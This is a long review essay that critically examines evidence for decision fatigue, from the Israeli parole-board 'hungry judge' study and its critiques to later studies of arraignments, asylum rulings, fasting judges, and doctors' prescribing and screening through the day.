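Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, examined whether the rulings fitted the proposed explanation. They used the original data, obtained from Jonathan Levav, one of the 2011 authors, and accepted for the sake of argument that the order of cases was random.

The explanation is a version of ego depletion. Changing the status quo takes more justification than keeping it, so releasing a prisoner should use up more mental resources than refusing him. Daljord and colleagues noticed that the decline over a session should therefore depend on how the judge has ruled, as well as on how many cases the judge has heard. Suppose two judges have each heard ten cases since their last break, and one has granted six requests while the other has granted one. The judge who granted six should be more depleted, and so less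 likely to grant the eleventh.

They tested this with a model much like the original one:

score = judge's leniency + β₁ × (paroles granted so far this session) + β₂ × (position) + β₃ × (minutes elapsed) + case characteristics + chance

The judge grants parole when the score is above zero. If granting parole is especially tiring, β₁ should be negative. When Daljord and colleagues assumed that depletion works the same way in all judges, the estimates clearly contradicted the theory, because judges who had granted parole more often were more likely to grant it again. When they let the process differ between judges, they could firmly reject the theory for only some of them. Overall, they found little support for the theory.

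In their 2011 paper, Danziger and colleagues worried that judges might have a daily quota of approvals and turn strict once they had filled it. They found instead that a judge who had approved a large share of the day's earlier cases was more likely to approve the next one. They used this result to rule out a quota, but it also fits poorly with the idea that approvals wear a judge out.

One defense of the depletion theory is that a judge may be more lenient on some days than on others. Approvals would then cluster on the lenient days, which could hide some depletion. Daljord and colleagues' model leaves little room for this variation because it gives each judge a fixed level of leniency.

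Their result also leaves open the possibility of ordinary fatigue, in which each case tires the judge equally, whatever the outcome, and a tired judge refuses more. Daljord and colleagues did not test this broader idea, and they note that it is compatible with a wider range of patterns. It is therefore harder to refute, but the fall in approvals is also weaker evidence for it.

### How the timing of breaks could produce the pattern

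Glöckner asked what the records would look like if a judge never tired and decided every case on its merits, but wanted to finish on time for lunch. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved approval, as in the real records. Refusals took 5.21 minutes on average and approvals 7.37, with a standard deviation of two minutes for both. The simulated judge had an hour for each session. If the next case would have run past the hour, she took her break and heard that case first when she returned.

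The hypothetical judge needed to know only roughly how long the case would take, not how she would decide it. Glöckner suggests that a real judge could guess this from the thickness of the file or from whether a lawyer was present.

Now suppose five minutes remain. Only 12% of approvals are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of refusals. Out of 100 cases that might come next, 36 are approvals, of which about 4 fit, and 64 are refusals, of which about 29 fit. Approvals therefore make up about 13% of the cases the judge actually starts:

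(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The same assumptions give the figures for other amounts of time.

| Minutes left | Approvals that fit | Refusals that fit | Approvals among cases started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

This is selective dropout, a distortion that arises when one kind of case is more likely to be missing from the end of sessions. The judge's standard stays the same, but late in a session she hears fewer of the cases she would have approved.

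Plotting approvals by position, as Danziger and colleagues did, also produces the distortion. A session can include a thirteenth case only if all thirteen fit into the hour, at an average of about 4.6 minutes each. Such sessions consist mostly of refusals, so the approval rate in the simulation fell towards zero at late positions.

It also explains why approvals are more common just after a break. Approvals make up 36% of the cases but take longer, so they fill about 44% of the hearing time. The end of the hour should therefore interrupt an approval about 44% of the time, and the interrupted case opens the next session. Glöckner's simulated sessions did begin with an approval rate of about 45%.

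The strength of the distortion depends on how much case lengths vary. In the real records the standard deviation was about five minutes rather than two, so many approvals were short and many refusals long. Glöckner also ran a version with a skewed distribution of times, which is closer to the real records. With its settings, approvals would make up about 28% of the cases started with five minutes left, instead of 13%. He reports a similar overall pattern, but judging from these percentages, the selection seems weaker when case lengths are more realistic.

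The main objection is that the judges may not have been able to look ahead, since the clerk gave them the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner admits that foresight is a strong assumption, and he simulated a judge without it, who stops only after a case has run past the limit. This rule alone produced no fall in approvals, because a case's length no longer affects whether it is heard.

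A fall reappeared when Glöckner added two features of the original study. First, Danziger and colleagues' graph leaves out the last 5% of the data from each session, to avoid showing positions with very few cases. The case that runs past the limit is more likely to be long, and therefore an approval, so leaving out final cases removes too many approvals. Second, the real rulings tended to cluster, so he made each ruling weakly correlated (0.10) with the one before it. With both features, approvals fell by only about 15 percentage points.

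Glöckner estimates that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. That leaves at least 20 of the 65 points unexplained. The real sessions started at 65%, not 45%, and the high rate at the very beginning of the day is hard to explain with cases held over from before a break. He could not check his account against the records, because the people who had given Danziger and colleagues access did not let them share the data with him. His simulation shows that a large fall can occur without any bias, but whether it did occur that way depends on what the judges knew when they decided to stop for lunch.

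### New files from the same boards

In August 2025, two of the original authors and two economists published a second analysis, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). They mainly wanted to know whether prisoners released early are less likely to return to prison. They treated position in the queue as a kind of lottery that gave some prisoners a better chance of release than others. This required showing that position affects parole, so they collected new files from the same setting, covering 2005, 2006 and 2008.

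The researchers began with 2,360 cases and removed 779 that judges had postponed for administrative reasons, 91 that the lawyer and the prosecution had settled beforehand, and 454 that were not new parole requests. After further exclusions, mostly for missing data, mismatched records and very long prison sentences, they analysed 804 rulings.

| | 2011 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings analysed | 1,112 | 804 |
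| Days of hearings | 50 | 82 |
| Requests | Parole and changes of conditions | New parole requests only |
| Postponements | Counted as refusals | Left out |
| Approved overall | 36% | 58% |
| Approvals from start to end of session | About 65% to near zero | About 60% to 30% |

Approvals fell again, but by about half as much. Postponements account for much of the difference in overall approval rates. Without them, the 2011 judges would have approved about 52% of requests.

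Meier and colleagues found that each place further back in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, after allowing for the prisoners' characteristics, the judge, the session and the day of the week. At that rate, a 30-point drop would take more than 20 places, and few prisoners were that far back. The median position was fourth or fifth, depending on the judge. A prisoner in tenth place had a chance about 12 points lower than a prisoner in first. If the first prisoner's chance was 60%, that difference is a d of about 0.27, a little less than Dang and colleagues found after their long laboratory task. Lakens's objection does not apply to an effect of this size.

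In the new files, judges postponed more cases and refused more as a session went on. This suggests that postponements account for only part of the original fall in approvals, since approvals also fell among the cases the judges decided. When Meier and colleagues counted postponements as refusals, as in the 2011 study, their estimates did not change much.

The critics were partly right about lawyers. Meier and colleagues compared 12 characteristics across positions and found that all but legal representation were balanced. Prisoners among the first three of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those heard later, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole than similar prisoners without one. Multiplying the two suggests that lawyers account for only about three points of the difference between early and late cases. Approvals fell with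 position both among prisoners who had lawyers and among those who did not, and they still fell when Meier and colleagues reweighted the data so that early and late prisoners had lawyers equally often.

Meier and colleagues tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges hold long cases over until after a break, the fall should largely disappear when the first or last cases of each session are excluded. Meier and colleagues left out the first three cases, then the last three, and found a smaller but still substantial fall each time. The fall also remained when they left out the last five minutes of each session or accounted for the length of the previous case. They also kept the last 5% of the data, which Glöckner's version without foresight depends on removing.

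Another test by Meier and colleagues can't rule out the kind of scheduling that Glöckner describes. Under such scheduling, cases should get shorter towards the end of a session. They found no such trend, with an estimated change of 0.04 minutes per position. But the standard error was 0.16 minutes, so the data are compatible with cases getting about a quarter of a minute shorter at each position. Over ten positions, that adds up to more than the difference in length between approvals and refusals in 2011.

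The results on reoffending give another reason for caution. Each place further back in the queue raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by 0.89 percentage points. Meier and colleagues assume that position affects reoffending only through parole, so they in effect divide 0.89 by 1.38, the percentage-point fall in the chance of parole for each place. They estimate that early release lowers the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. That is a surprisingly large effect for leaving prison some months early, given that only 42% of all the prisoners in the sample returned.

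The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 26 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller. A simpler explanation is that riskier prisoners tended to come later in the queue, in which case the judges may have had good reasons to refuse them. Meier and colleagues consider this possibility and note that their data do not include pending charges or unfavourable expert reports. They argue that such hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the effect of position on parole. This is reassuring only if the recorded characteristics are a good guide to the hidden ones.

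The published descriptions of how cases were ordered also conflict. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended on when the lawyers arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said that the boards worked through one prison at a time and left prisoners without lawyers until last. In the 2025 paper, officials say that the Israel Prison Service set the order at random, but that late prison vans, and sometimes late lawyers, could change it. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the new files had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times can't have determined the order for everyone.

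Some of these accounts could be true together. The Prison Service might have drawn up a random list that the boards then rearranged as vans and lawyers arrived. A random order would make early and late prisoners alike, but an order that depended on lawyers or vans could put certain prisoners, or those from certain prisons, last. Meier and colleagues found that adjusting for the prison made little difference. Nobody has published the original lists, which would show how far the hearings departed from them.

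The 2025 paper makes it more likely that approvals fell during sessions at these boards, and that the fall was much smaller than the 2011 graph suggested. Levav and Avnaim-Pesso worked on both papers and the hearings come from the same setting, so it is not an independent replication. Meier and colleagues list mental fatigue, hunger and worsening mood as possible causes, but the paper doesn't identify which is responsible. They also find that one approval makes the next more likely, the pattern that counted against the status-quo theory. The cause doesn't matter for their purposes as long as it is unrelated to the prisoners.

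### The study as an argument for AI in courts

*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes how writers on AI in law use the original "hungry judge" result to answer worries about biased decision software. They argue that if hunger sways human judges so easily, courts have less to lose by relying on an algorithm. Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar in Münster, objects that the effect is doubtful and that weak evidence leads people to misunderstand the problem they are trying to solve. For example, if the parole pattern arose because judges were tired, more breaks might help, as Meier and colleagues suggest. But if it arose because prisoners without lawyers did worse and went last, those prisoners would still lack lawyers under software that ignored the time of day.

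## Later hearings and fasting judges in other courts

If hearing case after case makes judges stricter, the pattern should also appear outside two Israeli parole boards. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, tested this using 96,318 arraignments that 41 judges heard in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. At these short hearings, people just arrested learn the charges against them, and a judge decides whether they can go home while they wait for trial.

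### Arraignments before and after meals

The judges released 58% of the defendants without conditions. In most other cases they set bail, money that a defendant must deposit to go home and loses if they don't return to court. Only about 7% of the defendants given bail could pay it at the hearing, so defendants given bail were usually jailed.

This court is in one respect a better place to look for fatigue than the parole boards, because its judges can't postpone long cases until after lunch, as the judge in Glöckner's simulation did. The timetable sets the breaks, and judges generally know nothing about a case until it begins. One judge presides over a day shift from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., with lunch from 1 to 2:15, and one over an evening shift from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m., with dinner from 9:15 to 10:15.

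The order of cases is a problem, though. The court must hear defendants within 24 hours of their arrest and generally takes them in order of arrest, so those who appear at nine in the morning may differ from those who appear at noon.

The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m. and by almost 10 points between 5 and 6:30 p.m. These drops are consistent with rapid tiring, but the share of felony charges, the share of defendants with publicly funded lawyers and the balance between the two courtrooms also changed during the day.

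Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the defendant's age, sex, race, housing and criminal record, and for the charge, the type of lawyer, the courtroom and the judge. They combined two statistical models. One uses a case's characteristics to predict when the court will hear it, and the other uses those characteristics and the hour to predict whether the judge will release the defendant. In a large sample, the method gives a sound estimate if either model is right, provided the records include everything that affects both the hour and the decision.

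After this adjustment, the release rate was about 6 points lower at 1 p.m. than at 10 a.m., and about 6 points lower at 9:15 p.m. than at 6 p.m. It stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and after dinner. The difference between the 20-point and 6-point morning declines doesn't measure the effect of case mix, because the two figures cover different hours and the adjusted estimates for the start of a shift are too imprecise to use. Shroff and Vamvourellis conclude only that the recorded characteristics explain much but not all of the early decline.

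With an average of 58%, a fall of 6 percentage points is an effect size (d) of about 0.14, half the difference between first and tenth place in the newer parole files. The two falls come at a similar stage of the shift but at different times of day, so the body clock is unlikely to explain both. Accumulated work or unrecorded differences between defendants could explain them.

The lunch break allows a cleaner test because defendants heard just before it closely resembled those heard just after, so the comparison depends less on statistical adjustment. If lunch undid the morning's tiredness, the release rate should have risen by several points. The rate rose by 0.5 points from the last half-hour before lunch to the first half-hour after it (95% confidence interval −2 to 3), which rules out a full recovery of the 6 points. The rate didn't clearly change after dinner either, although judges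 sometimes worked through that break.

A 75-minute lunch may be too short to restore a tired judge, as the glutamate account might suggest. If so, the release rate should have kept falling in the afternoon, unless judges tire in the first few hours and then get no worse.

Arraignments also have no clear default decision. Release is the obvious choice for a first-time defendant on a minor charge, and bail for someone who has missed many court dates. Shroff and Vamvourellis therefore tried treating agreement with the prosecutor as the default, using 39,157 cases with a recorded request. Judges agreed to 99% of requests for release, but set bail in only 57% of the cases where prosecutors asked for it. Overall agreement hardly changed during a session. It was 2.7 percentage points lower in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before, as would be expected if judges tired during a session,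 but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

The data leave out cases that ended at the arraignment with a dismissal or a guilty plea. If tired judges or lawyers hurried more defendants into pleas, the mix of remaining cases would change during the session, and the release rate could fail to show some of the effect.

Release decisions depended more on the judge than on the time of day. Among cases with identical recorded characteristics, judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. A judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would therefore have a release rate about 20 points higher than a judge one standard deviation stricter than average. That difference is more than three times the largest adjusted change within a session.

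### Traffic charges and bail amounts

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found a larger decline in the traffic courts of Pulaski County, Arkansas. They collected the county's traffic cases for 2019 and 2020, in which 16,513 charges reached a hearing. At an arraignment, the driver enters a plea and the judge can dismiss a charge on the spot. The arraignments they observed took a median of about a minute. One judge told them that the default is to confirm the charge, because it usually rests on an officer's testimony and only a trial allows time to challenge that testimony.

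Dismissals at arraignments fell from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at the end, or about 3 percentage points an hour. The effect size (d) was nearly 0.4, more than twice that of the fall in the city's release rate. The size of fines did not change with the time of the hearing, although Hemrajani and Hobert had expected tired judges to default to the maximum fine, which drivers pay if they settle without going to court.

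Trials showed no decline. Hemrajani and Hobert had predicted this, because a trial takes an hour or two and its outcome matters more. A driver whose charge is not dismissed at arraignment can still contest it at trial, so a hurried judge at arraignment can leave the question for later. But the trials covered only 1,793 charges, and a judge can hear only a few trials in a session, so the data are a weak test of whether long runs of trials tire judges.

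The interpretation of the arraignment result depends on how the cases were ordered. Court staff said that the number and severity of the charges did not affect the order, and Hemrajani and Hobert controlled for the offence, the judge, the number of charges, the driver's plea and whether the driver had a lawyer. But judges hear cases in the order clerks process them. If clerks process drivers as they arrive, the early cases may involve more organised people, who may also bring better paperwork. Hemrajani and Hobert add that judges might have a quota of dismissals, or might expect a run of similar cases to end and rule accordingly.

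In *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) examined 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions, using case order and session length as indirect measures of fatigue. They linked fatigue to less engagement by one judge and to changes in the bail amounts that two judges set. They found no evidence that fatigue changed how often judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations, which agrees with the much larger arraignment study. Because the study covered so few judges, one judge's habits could explain much of the result.

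### Asylum seekers who did better later

*Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 386,109 asylum decisions in American immigration courts and found the opposite pattern, with judges becoming more lenient as a sequence of cases went on. The leniency persisted after breaks and was stronger among more experienced judges. In 20,796 decisions from eighteenth-century London, juries also grew more lenient.

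Plonsky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers want to be consistent, or at least to appear consistent. The first case in a sequence has no earlier ruling to conflict with, but a later applicant who is refused might point to a similar person who was accepted. If refused applicants are the ones most likely to challenge a ruling, a judge can avoid challenges by tending to rule for applicants.

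Ordinary fatigue explains these results poorly. Leniency alone doesn't rule it out, since a tired judge might find it easier to grant asylum than to justify a refusal. But if fatigue were the cause, rest should make judges stricter again, and experienced judges should be less affected if experience makes the work more routine. An earlier version of the research, *Best to Be Last* (Plonsky, Steiner and colleagues, 2019), includes three controlled experiments in which laypeople behaved similarly. These experiments make it less likely that court scheduling produced the whole pattern, though they don't show that judges and laypeople share a motive.

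| Study | Decisions | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meier and colleagues | 804 parole rulings | Place in the queue since the last break | Approvals about 12 points lower in tenth place than in first |
| Shroff and Vamvourellis | 96,318 arraignments | Hour within each session | Releases fall about 6 points before meals and stay flat after them |
| Shroff and Vamvourellis | The same arraignments | Half-hours either side of lunch | No clear change in releases |
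| Hemrajani and Hobert | 16,513 traffic charges | Time since the session began | Dismissals fall about 3 points an hour at arraignments, with no trend at trials |
| Torres and Williams | 284 bail hearings | Case order and session length | Bail amounts change, but agreement with prosecutors does not |
| Plonsky and colleagues | 386,109 asylum decisions | Place in the sequence | Decisions become more lenient and stay so over breaks |

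Fatigue could explain all these results only if it made judges stricter in some courts and more lenient in others, and if breaks restored them in only some courts. To support an explanation that flexible, researchers need an independent way to tell which decision is easier in each court. The traffic study comes closest to providing one, because a judge explained the default and the researchers used it to predict the direction of the effect, but their prediction about fines failed.

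### Judges who fast

None of these studies separates tiredness from hunger, because judges usually rest and eat at the same time. Studying judges during Ramadan comes closer to isolating hunger, because observant Muslims neither eat nor drink from dawn to sunset that month.

Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, used criminal cases from Pakistan from 1950 to 2016 and from India from 1997 to 2018. They describe the sample as roughly half a million cases, but the main analyses cover about 378,000. Muslim judges decided about 23,800 of these.

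The design relies on differences in the length of the fast. Ramadan follows a lunar calendar and moves through the seasons, so the same court has long fasts in some years and short ones in others. The length also varies with latitude, by up to two hours between Indian districts on the same day. Both countries assign cases to judges at random, subject to workload, so non-Muslim judges provide a comparison group. Mehmood and colleagues inferred judges' religion from their names and did not observe who fasted.

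The table gives the estimated change in the acquittal rate for each extra hour of fasting, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Muslim judges | Non-Muslim judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | +4.2 (0.1 to 8.3) | +1.2 (−4.3 to 6.7) |
| India | +6.7 (−0.5 to 14.0) | +3.2 (−1.2 to 7.7) |

Mehmood and colleagues conclude that fasting makes Muslim judges more lenient, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Non-Muslim judges also acquitted somewhat more often when the days of Ramadan were longer, and the estimates for the two groups differ by only about 3 points in each country. If the estimates are independent, that difference is smaller than its standard error.

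Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reran the analysis, found no coding errors and obtained the same figures. The Pakistani result held when Wu used different control variables and when he allowed for similarities among cases decided by the same judge, but it was no longer statistically significant when he allowed for similarities among cases decided in the same month. Wu still considers the finding robust. The monthly check deserves some weight, however, because the length of the fast varies mostly by month, so thousands of cases may contain far fewer independent comparisons.

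Even if the effect is real, hunger may not be the cause. Muslim judges in India acquitted about 20 percentage points more often in Ramadan than in other months, but Ramadan also brings prayer, disturbed sleep and an expectation of mercy. In the news report *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), Mehmood links the leniency to "the idea of clemency inherent in the Muslim ritual". Pakistani judges told him they were "too lenient" during the month, so at least some of them know about the change.

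Comparing long fasts with short ones partly separates the effect of hunger from that of Ramadan's call to mercy, which applies all month however long the days are. But a longer fast may also make the ritual feel more intense, strengthening the norm of mercy as well as increasing hunger. In India, the estimated leniency persisted for several months after Ramadan. That estimate is imprecise, but hunger would not easily explain an effect that outlasted the fast.

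The study is evidence against the idea that hunger makes judges harsher. Either hunger doesn't have that effect, or something else about the fast outweighs it. The study provides much less evidence about fatigue, because the records give the date of a decision (only the month in Pakistan) but not the hour or the case's place in the queue. Judges handled as many cases during long fasts as during short ones, so a lighter caseload doesn't explain the leniency.

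Mehmood and colleagues also argue that the more lenient decisions were no worse, and perhaps better. Higher courts overturned 22% of the 19,914 Indian cases that went to appeal. Each extra hour of fasting lowered that rate by about one percentage point for Muslim judges relative to non-Muslim judges. A change in threshold could produce the same result without a gain in sensitivity. If judges acquit more of the borderline defendants, the remaining convictions rest on stronger evidence, and fewer of them should be overturned on appeal. This effect would be largest if convicted defendants bring most of the appeals.

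Mehmood and colleagues also checked whether acquitted defendants later faced new charges, and found that longer fasts did not lead to more new cases. If fasting judges were only applying a lower standard for acquittal, they should have freed more guilty people, some of whom would have offended again. However, the researchers had to trace defendants by name, and mistaken or missed matches could hide a small increase.

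## Prescribing, test ordering and referral through the clinic day

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day* (2014) reports that the parole study led Jeffrey Linder, a physician in Boston, to wonder whether time of day affected medical decisions too. He and his colleagues studied antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections. Antibiotics don't cure a cold, but a doctor may find it easier to prescribe them than to explain to a disappointed patient why they won't help.

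### Antibiotics and opioids

Linder and colleagues (2014) analysed 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians, who prescribed antibiotics at 44% of those visits. Modest (2015), in *Primary Care Corner with Geoffrey Modest MD*, reports that prescribing was 14% higher in the third hour of a morning or afternoon session than in the first, and 26% higher in the fourth.

About 65% of the visits were for illnesses such as colds, flu and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines never recommend antibiotics. Clinicians prescribed them anyway at about 26% of these visits at 8 a.m., 33% at 11 a.m., 31% at 1 p.m. and 34% at 4 p.m. The small dip at 1 p.m. could mean that lunch restored the clinicians slightly, or that some had only just started work. Modest points out that the 8 a.m. rate was already high. If clinicians had kept to that rate all day, they would still have written most of the unneeded prescriptions.

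Neprash and Barnett (2019), in *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing*, found a similar rise for opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. They studied 678,319 appointments with 5,603 American primary care doctors in 2017. The patients had a new painful condition, had no opioid prescription in the past year, and had booked more than two days ahead. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, doctors prescribed opioids at 4.0% of their first three appointments of the day and 5.3% of their nineteenth to twenty-first.

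That is an effect size (d) of about 0.16. Neprash and Barnett summarise Linder's result as a rise from about 40% to 48% over the day, which gives a d of 0.18. Both effects are close to the d of 0.14 for the fall in release rates at American arraignments. If the opioid rate had stayed at its early level, the doctors would have written 4,459 fewer prescriptions, or about 14% of the total.

About a third of the increase in opioid prescribing came between the first three appointments and the next three. Most appointments lasted 15 minutes, so by then the doctors had been seeing patients for only about an hour. Either doctors tire very quickly, or the first patients of the day differ from later ones.

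Philpot, Khokhar and colleagues (2018), in *Time of Day is Associated with Opioid Prescribing for Low Back Pain*, studied 2,772 visits to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, about 20% of which ended with an opioid prescription. The odds of a prescription were 1.6 times as high in the fourth hour of a session as in the first (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.36). But the third hour was not clearly different from the first, and the afternoon was not clearly different from the morning. Philpot and colleagues divided the day in three ways and got a significant result from two, so the evidence is weaker than it would seem from the fourth-hour result alone.

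### Screening orders and operations

If tired doctors avoid effort, they should also be less likely to bring up a test that the patient hasn't asked about. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) examined cancer screening at 33 practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Under national guidelines, 19,254 of the patients were due for breast cancer screening and 33,468 for bowel cancer screening.

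Doctors ordered mammograms for 64% of the eligible women they saw at 8 a.m., 49% at 11 a.m., 56% at noon and 48% at 4 p.m. Orders for bowel cancer tests fell from 37% at 8 a.m. to 23% at 5 p.m. After adjustment, the odds of a mammogram order at 4 p.m. were about half those at 8 a.m. This corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.4, more than twice that in either the antibiotic or the opioid study.

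Later visits didn't make up for the missing orders. Within a year, 33% of the women with 8 a.m. appointments had a mammogram, compared with 18% of those with 5 p.m. appointments.

Hsiang and colleagues suggest decision fatigue as one of several explanations. Doctors who are running late may leave screening for the next visit, and patients at the end of the day may want to go home. Doctors may also stop bringing up screening after several patients have said no.

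Persson and colleagues (2019) found an even larger change among surgeons at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic. The chance of a surgeon booking a patient for an operation fell from about 40% to about 20% across a half-day (a d of about 0.5). Healthcare Economist quotes their estimate that the odds fell by 10.5% with each further patient (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%).

In the interview *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, the researchers describe the clinic as a natural experiment, in which circumstance assigns people to conditions almost at random. They say neither the patient's problem nor any personal characteristic should affect the order of appointments, and Swedish surgeons have no financial reason to operate or not. This is a stronger design than comparing patients who chose their own times. But the study covers only 848 appointments in 133 shifts at one hospital, and it relies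 on staff having scheduled patients as the researchers describe. Linköping University (2019), where the researchers work, presents the result as a sign that surgeons avoid big decisions late in the day.

### Newer and more mixed results

Four more recent studies looked for effects of fatigue on a wider range of decisions. None of their methods sections mentions a plan registered before the analysis, so it is hard to know which predictions the researchers made before they saw the data.

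In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) predicted how Australian doctors' use of five types of drug would change over the day. They reasoned that prescribing is the easier choice when patients want relief from symptoms, as with antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (drugs for anxiety and insomnia), but that doing nothing is easier with preventive drugs, such as statins for the heart and medicines for osteoporosis. They tested their predictions on 262,456 visits to 2,909 doctors from 2013 to 2016, then on a second sample from 2000 to 2003.

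The table shows how the odds of a prescription change over 15 more patients, which is about an average working day. The figures for the earlier period are approximate.

| Drug | Prediction | 2013–2016 | 2000–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | More | 9% higher | 6% higher |
| Opioids | More | No clear change | No clear change |
| Benzodiazepines | More | 6% lower | No clear change |
| Statins | Fewer | 21% lower | 29% lower |
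| Osteoporosis drugs | Fewer | 25% lower | 15% lower |

Three of the five predictions came true in both periods, but earlier studies had reported changes in prescribing of antibiotics, opioids and statins. Maier and colleagues knew of no earlier research on the other two, so these were harder to predict, and only the prediction about osteoporosis drugs was right. They suggest that opioid prescribing didn't increase because strict Australian rules make it the exception rather than the default. This is plausible, but they identified the default only after seeing the result.

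Doctors can also save effort by ordering fewer tests of any kind. Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg (2021), in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 doctors at five outpatient clinics in New Jersey, using 3,342 appointments. They predicted fewer tests and fewer diagnoses per patient in the last hour. Sixteen of the 20 doctors did order fewer tests, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.012). But the difference was significant for only four doctors individually, and one of those four ordered more tests in the last hour, 22 per patient compared with 15 in the first. Twelve of the 20 assessed fewer diagnoses late in the day, which could easily be chance. Test ordering often varied more between doctors than between hours. At one clinic, first-hour averages ranged from 5 to 15 tests per patient.

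In *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025) looked for fatigue that builds up over days instead of hours. They followed 43 doctors at two American hospitals, who typically worked seven days in a row and then had about a week off. The field has no agreed measure, so the researchers chose which events might indicate fatigue and described the study as exploratory. The events included prescribing two drugs that counteract each other, letting a patient's blood sugar fall too low, and ordering possibly unnecessary transfusions and head scans.

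If fatigue builds up, such events should become more common later in the working block. Kruer and colleagues found no clear trend, with the odds rising by 2% per day (95% confidence interval −4.5% to 9%). This is only weak evidence against an effect, because at the upper limit, the odds would be about two-thirds higher on the seventh day than on the first.

The odds of an event rose by about 11% for each additional patient a doctor had that day. Some increase is expected because each patient is another opportunity for something to go wrong. Events occurred on 23% of days, and doctors had a median of 13 patients. If each patient carried the same small, independent risk, adding one more would raise the odds by about 9% even if the doctor worked just as well.

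*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the four studies, covers about two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. The researchers included antibiotics for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain because earlier work suggested that fatigue affects such decisions. That work implied that antibiotic prescribing, at least, would rise through the day. Neither antibiotic prescribing nor X-ray ordering showed a consistent trend. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 9.7% of visits for respiratory infections at 8 a.m. and 8.8% at 4 p.m.

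Other decisions did change, though Gutman and colleagues hadn't predicted a direction for them. Sick leave fell from 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. to 8.0% at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% at 8 a.m. to 3.0% at noon, dropped to 2.4% at 1 p.m. and returned to 3.0% by 4 p.m. The drop around lunchtime is consistent with recovery during a break.

Gutman and colleagues interpret both changes as signs of fatigue. They argue that refusing sick leave suits the army and that an emergency referral is the cautious choice, as an earlier study of telephone nurses had suggested. But in their account tired doctors refuse what patients want, while the usual explanation for antibiotic prescribing in Boston is that tired doctors give in. There are also simpler explanations. Soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic first thing, and a doctor whose clinic is about to close may have nowhere else to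 send a worrying case. The analysis adjusted for each doctor's usual habits, but not for why soldiers sought sick leave or emergency care at different hours.

The 2025 systematic review by Maier and colleagues found similarly mixed results across healthcare, with 45% of tests supporting decision fatigue. The supportive results concerned diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment. The reviewers registered their plan in advance, searched 14,740 records and included 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. They assessed the studies with standard quality checklists and criticised the field's definitions and measures.

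If fatigue had no effect and the studies had no flaws, only about 5% of tests should be significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 45%. But the share of significant results doesn't measure how large the effects are or show what causes them. In very large samples, even a slight difference between morning and afternoon patients can be significant, while a small study can miss a real effect.

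### Different patients, late doctors and tired doctors

Patients often differ by time of day in ways that affect prescribing. In Neprash and Barnett's records, 30% of patients in a doctor's first six appointments had no chronic illness, compared with 37% from the thirteenth onwards. In the Australian study, antibiotic prescribing rose from 10% of first visits to 16.6% of fortieth visits, an increase of about 80% in the odds. The adjusted trend implies that the odds rose by only about 25% between those visits, which suggests that recorded differences between patients, doctors and days explain much of the rise.

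The Australian records also didn't show which patients had booked ahead. A practice might give early appointments to older patients with long-term conditions and keep later ones for people who fall ill that day. Antibiotic prescriptions would then rise through the day and statin prescriptions would fall, as the fatigue theory predicts, even if the doctors never got tired. Maier and colleagues adjusted for age and other characteristics, but they counted antibiotics among all visits, not just visits for infections. Finding the same trends in two periods doesn't rule out this explanation, because practices may have scheduled patients the same way both times.

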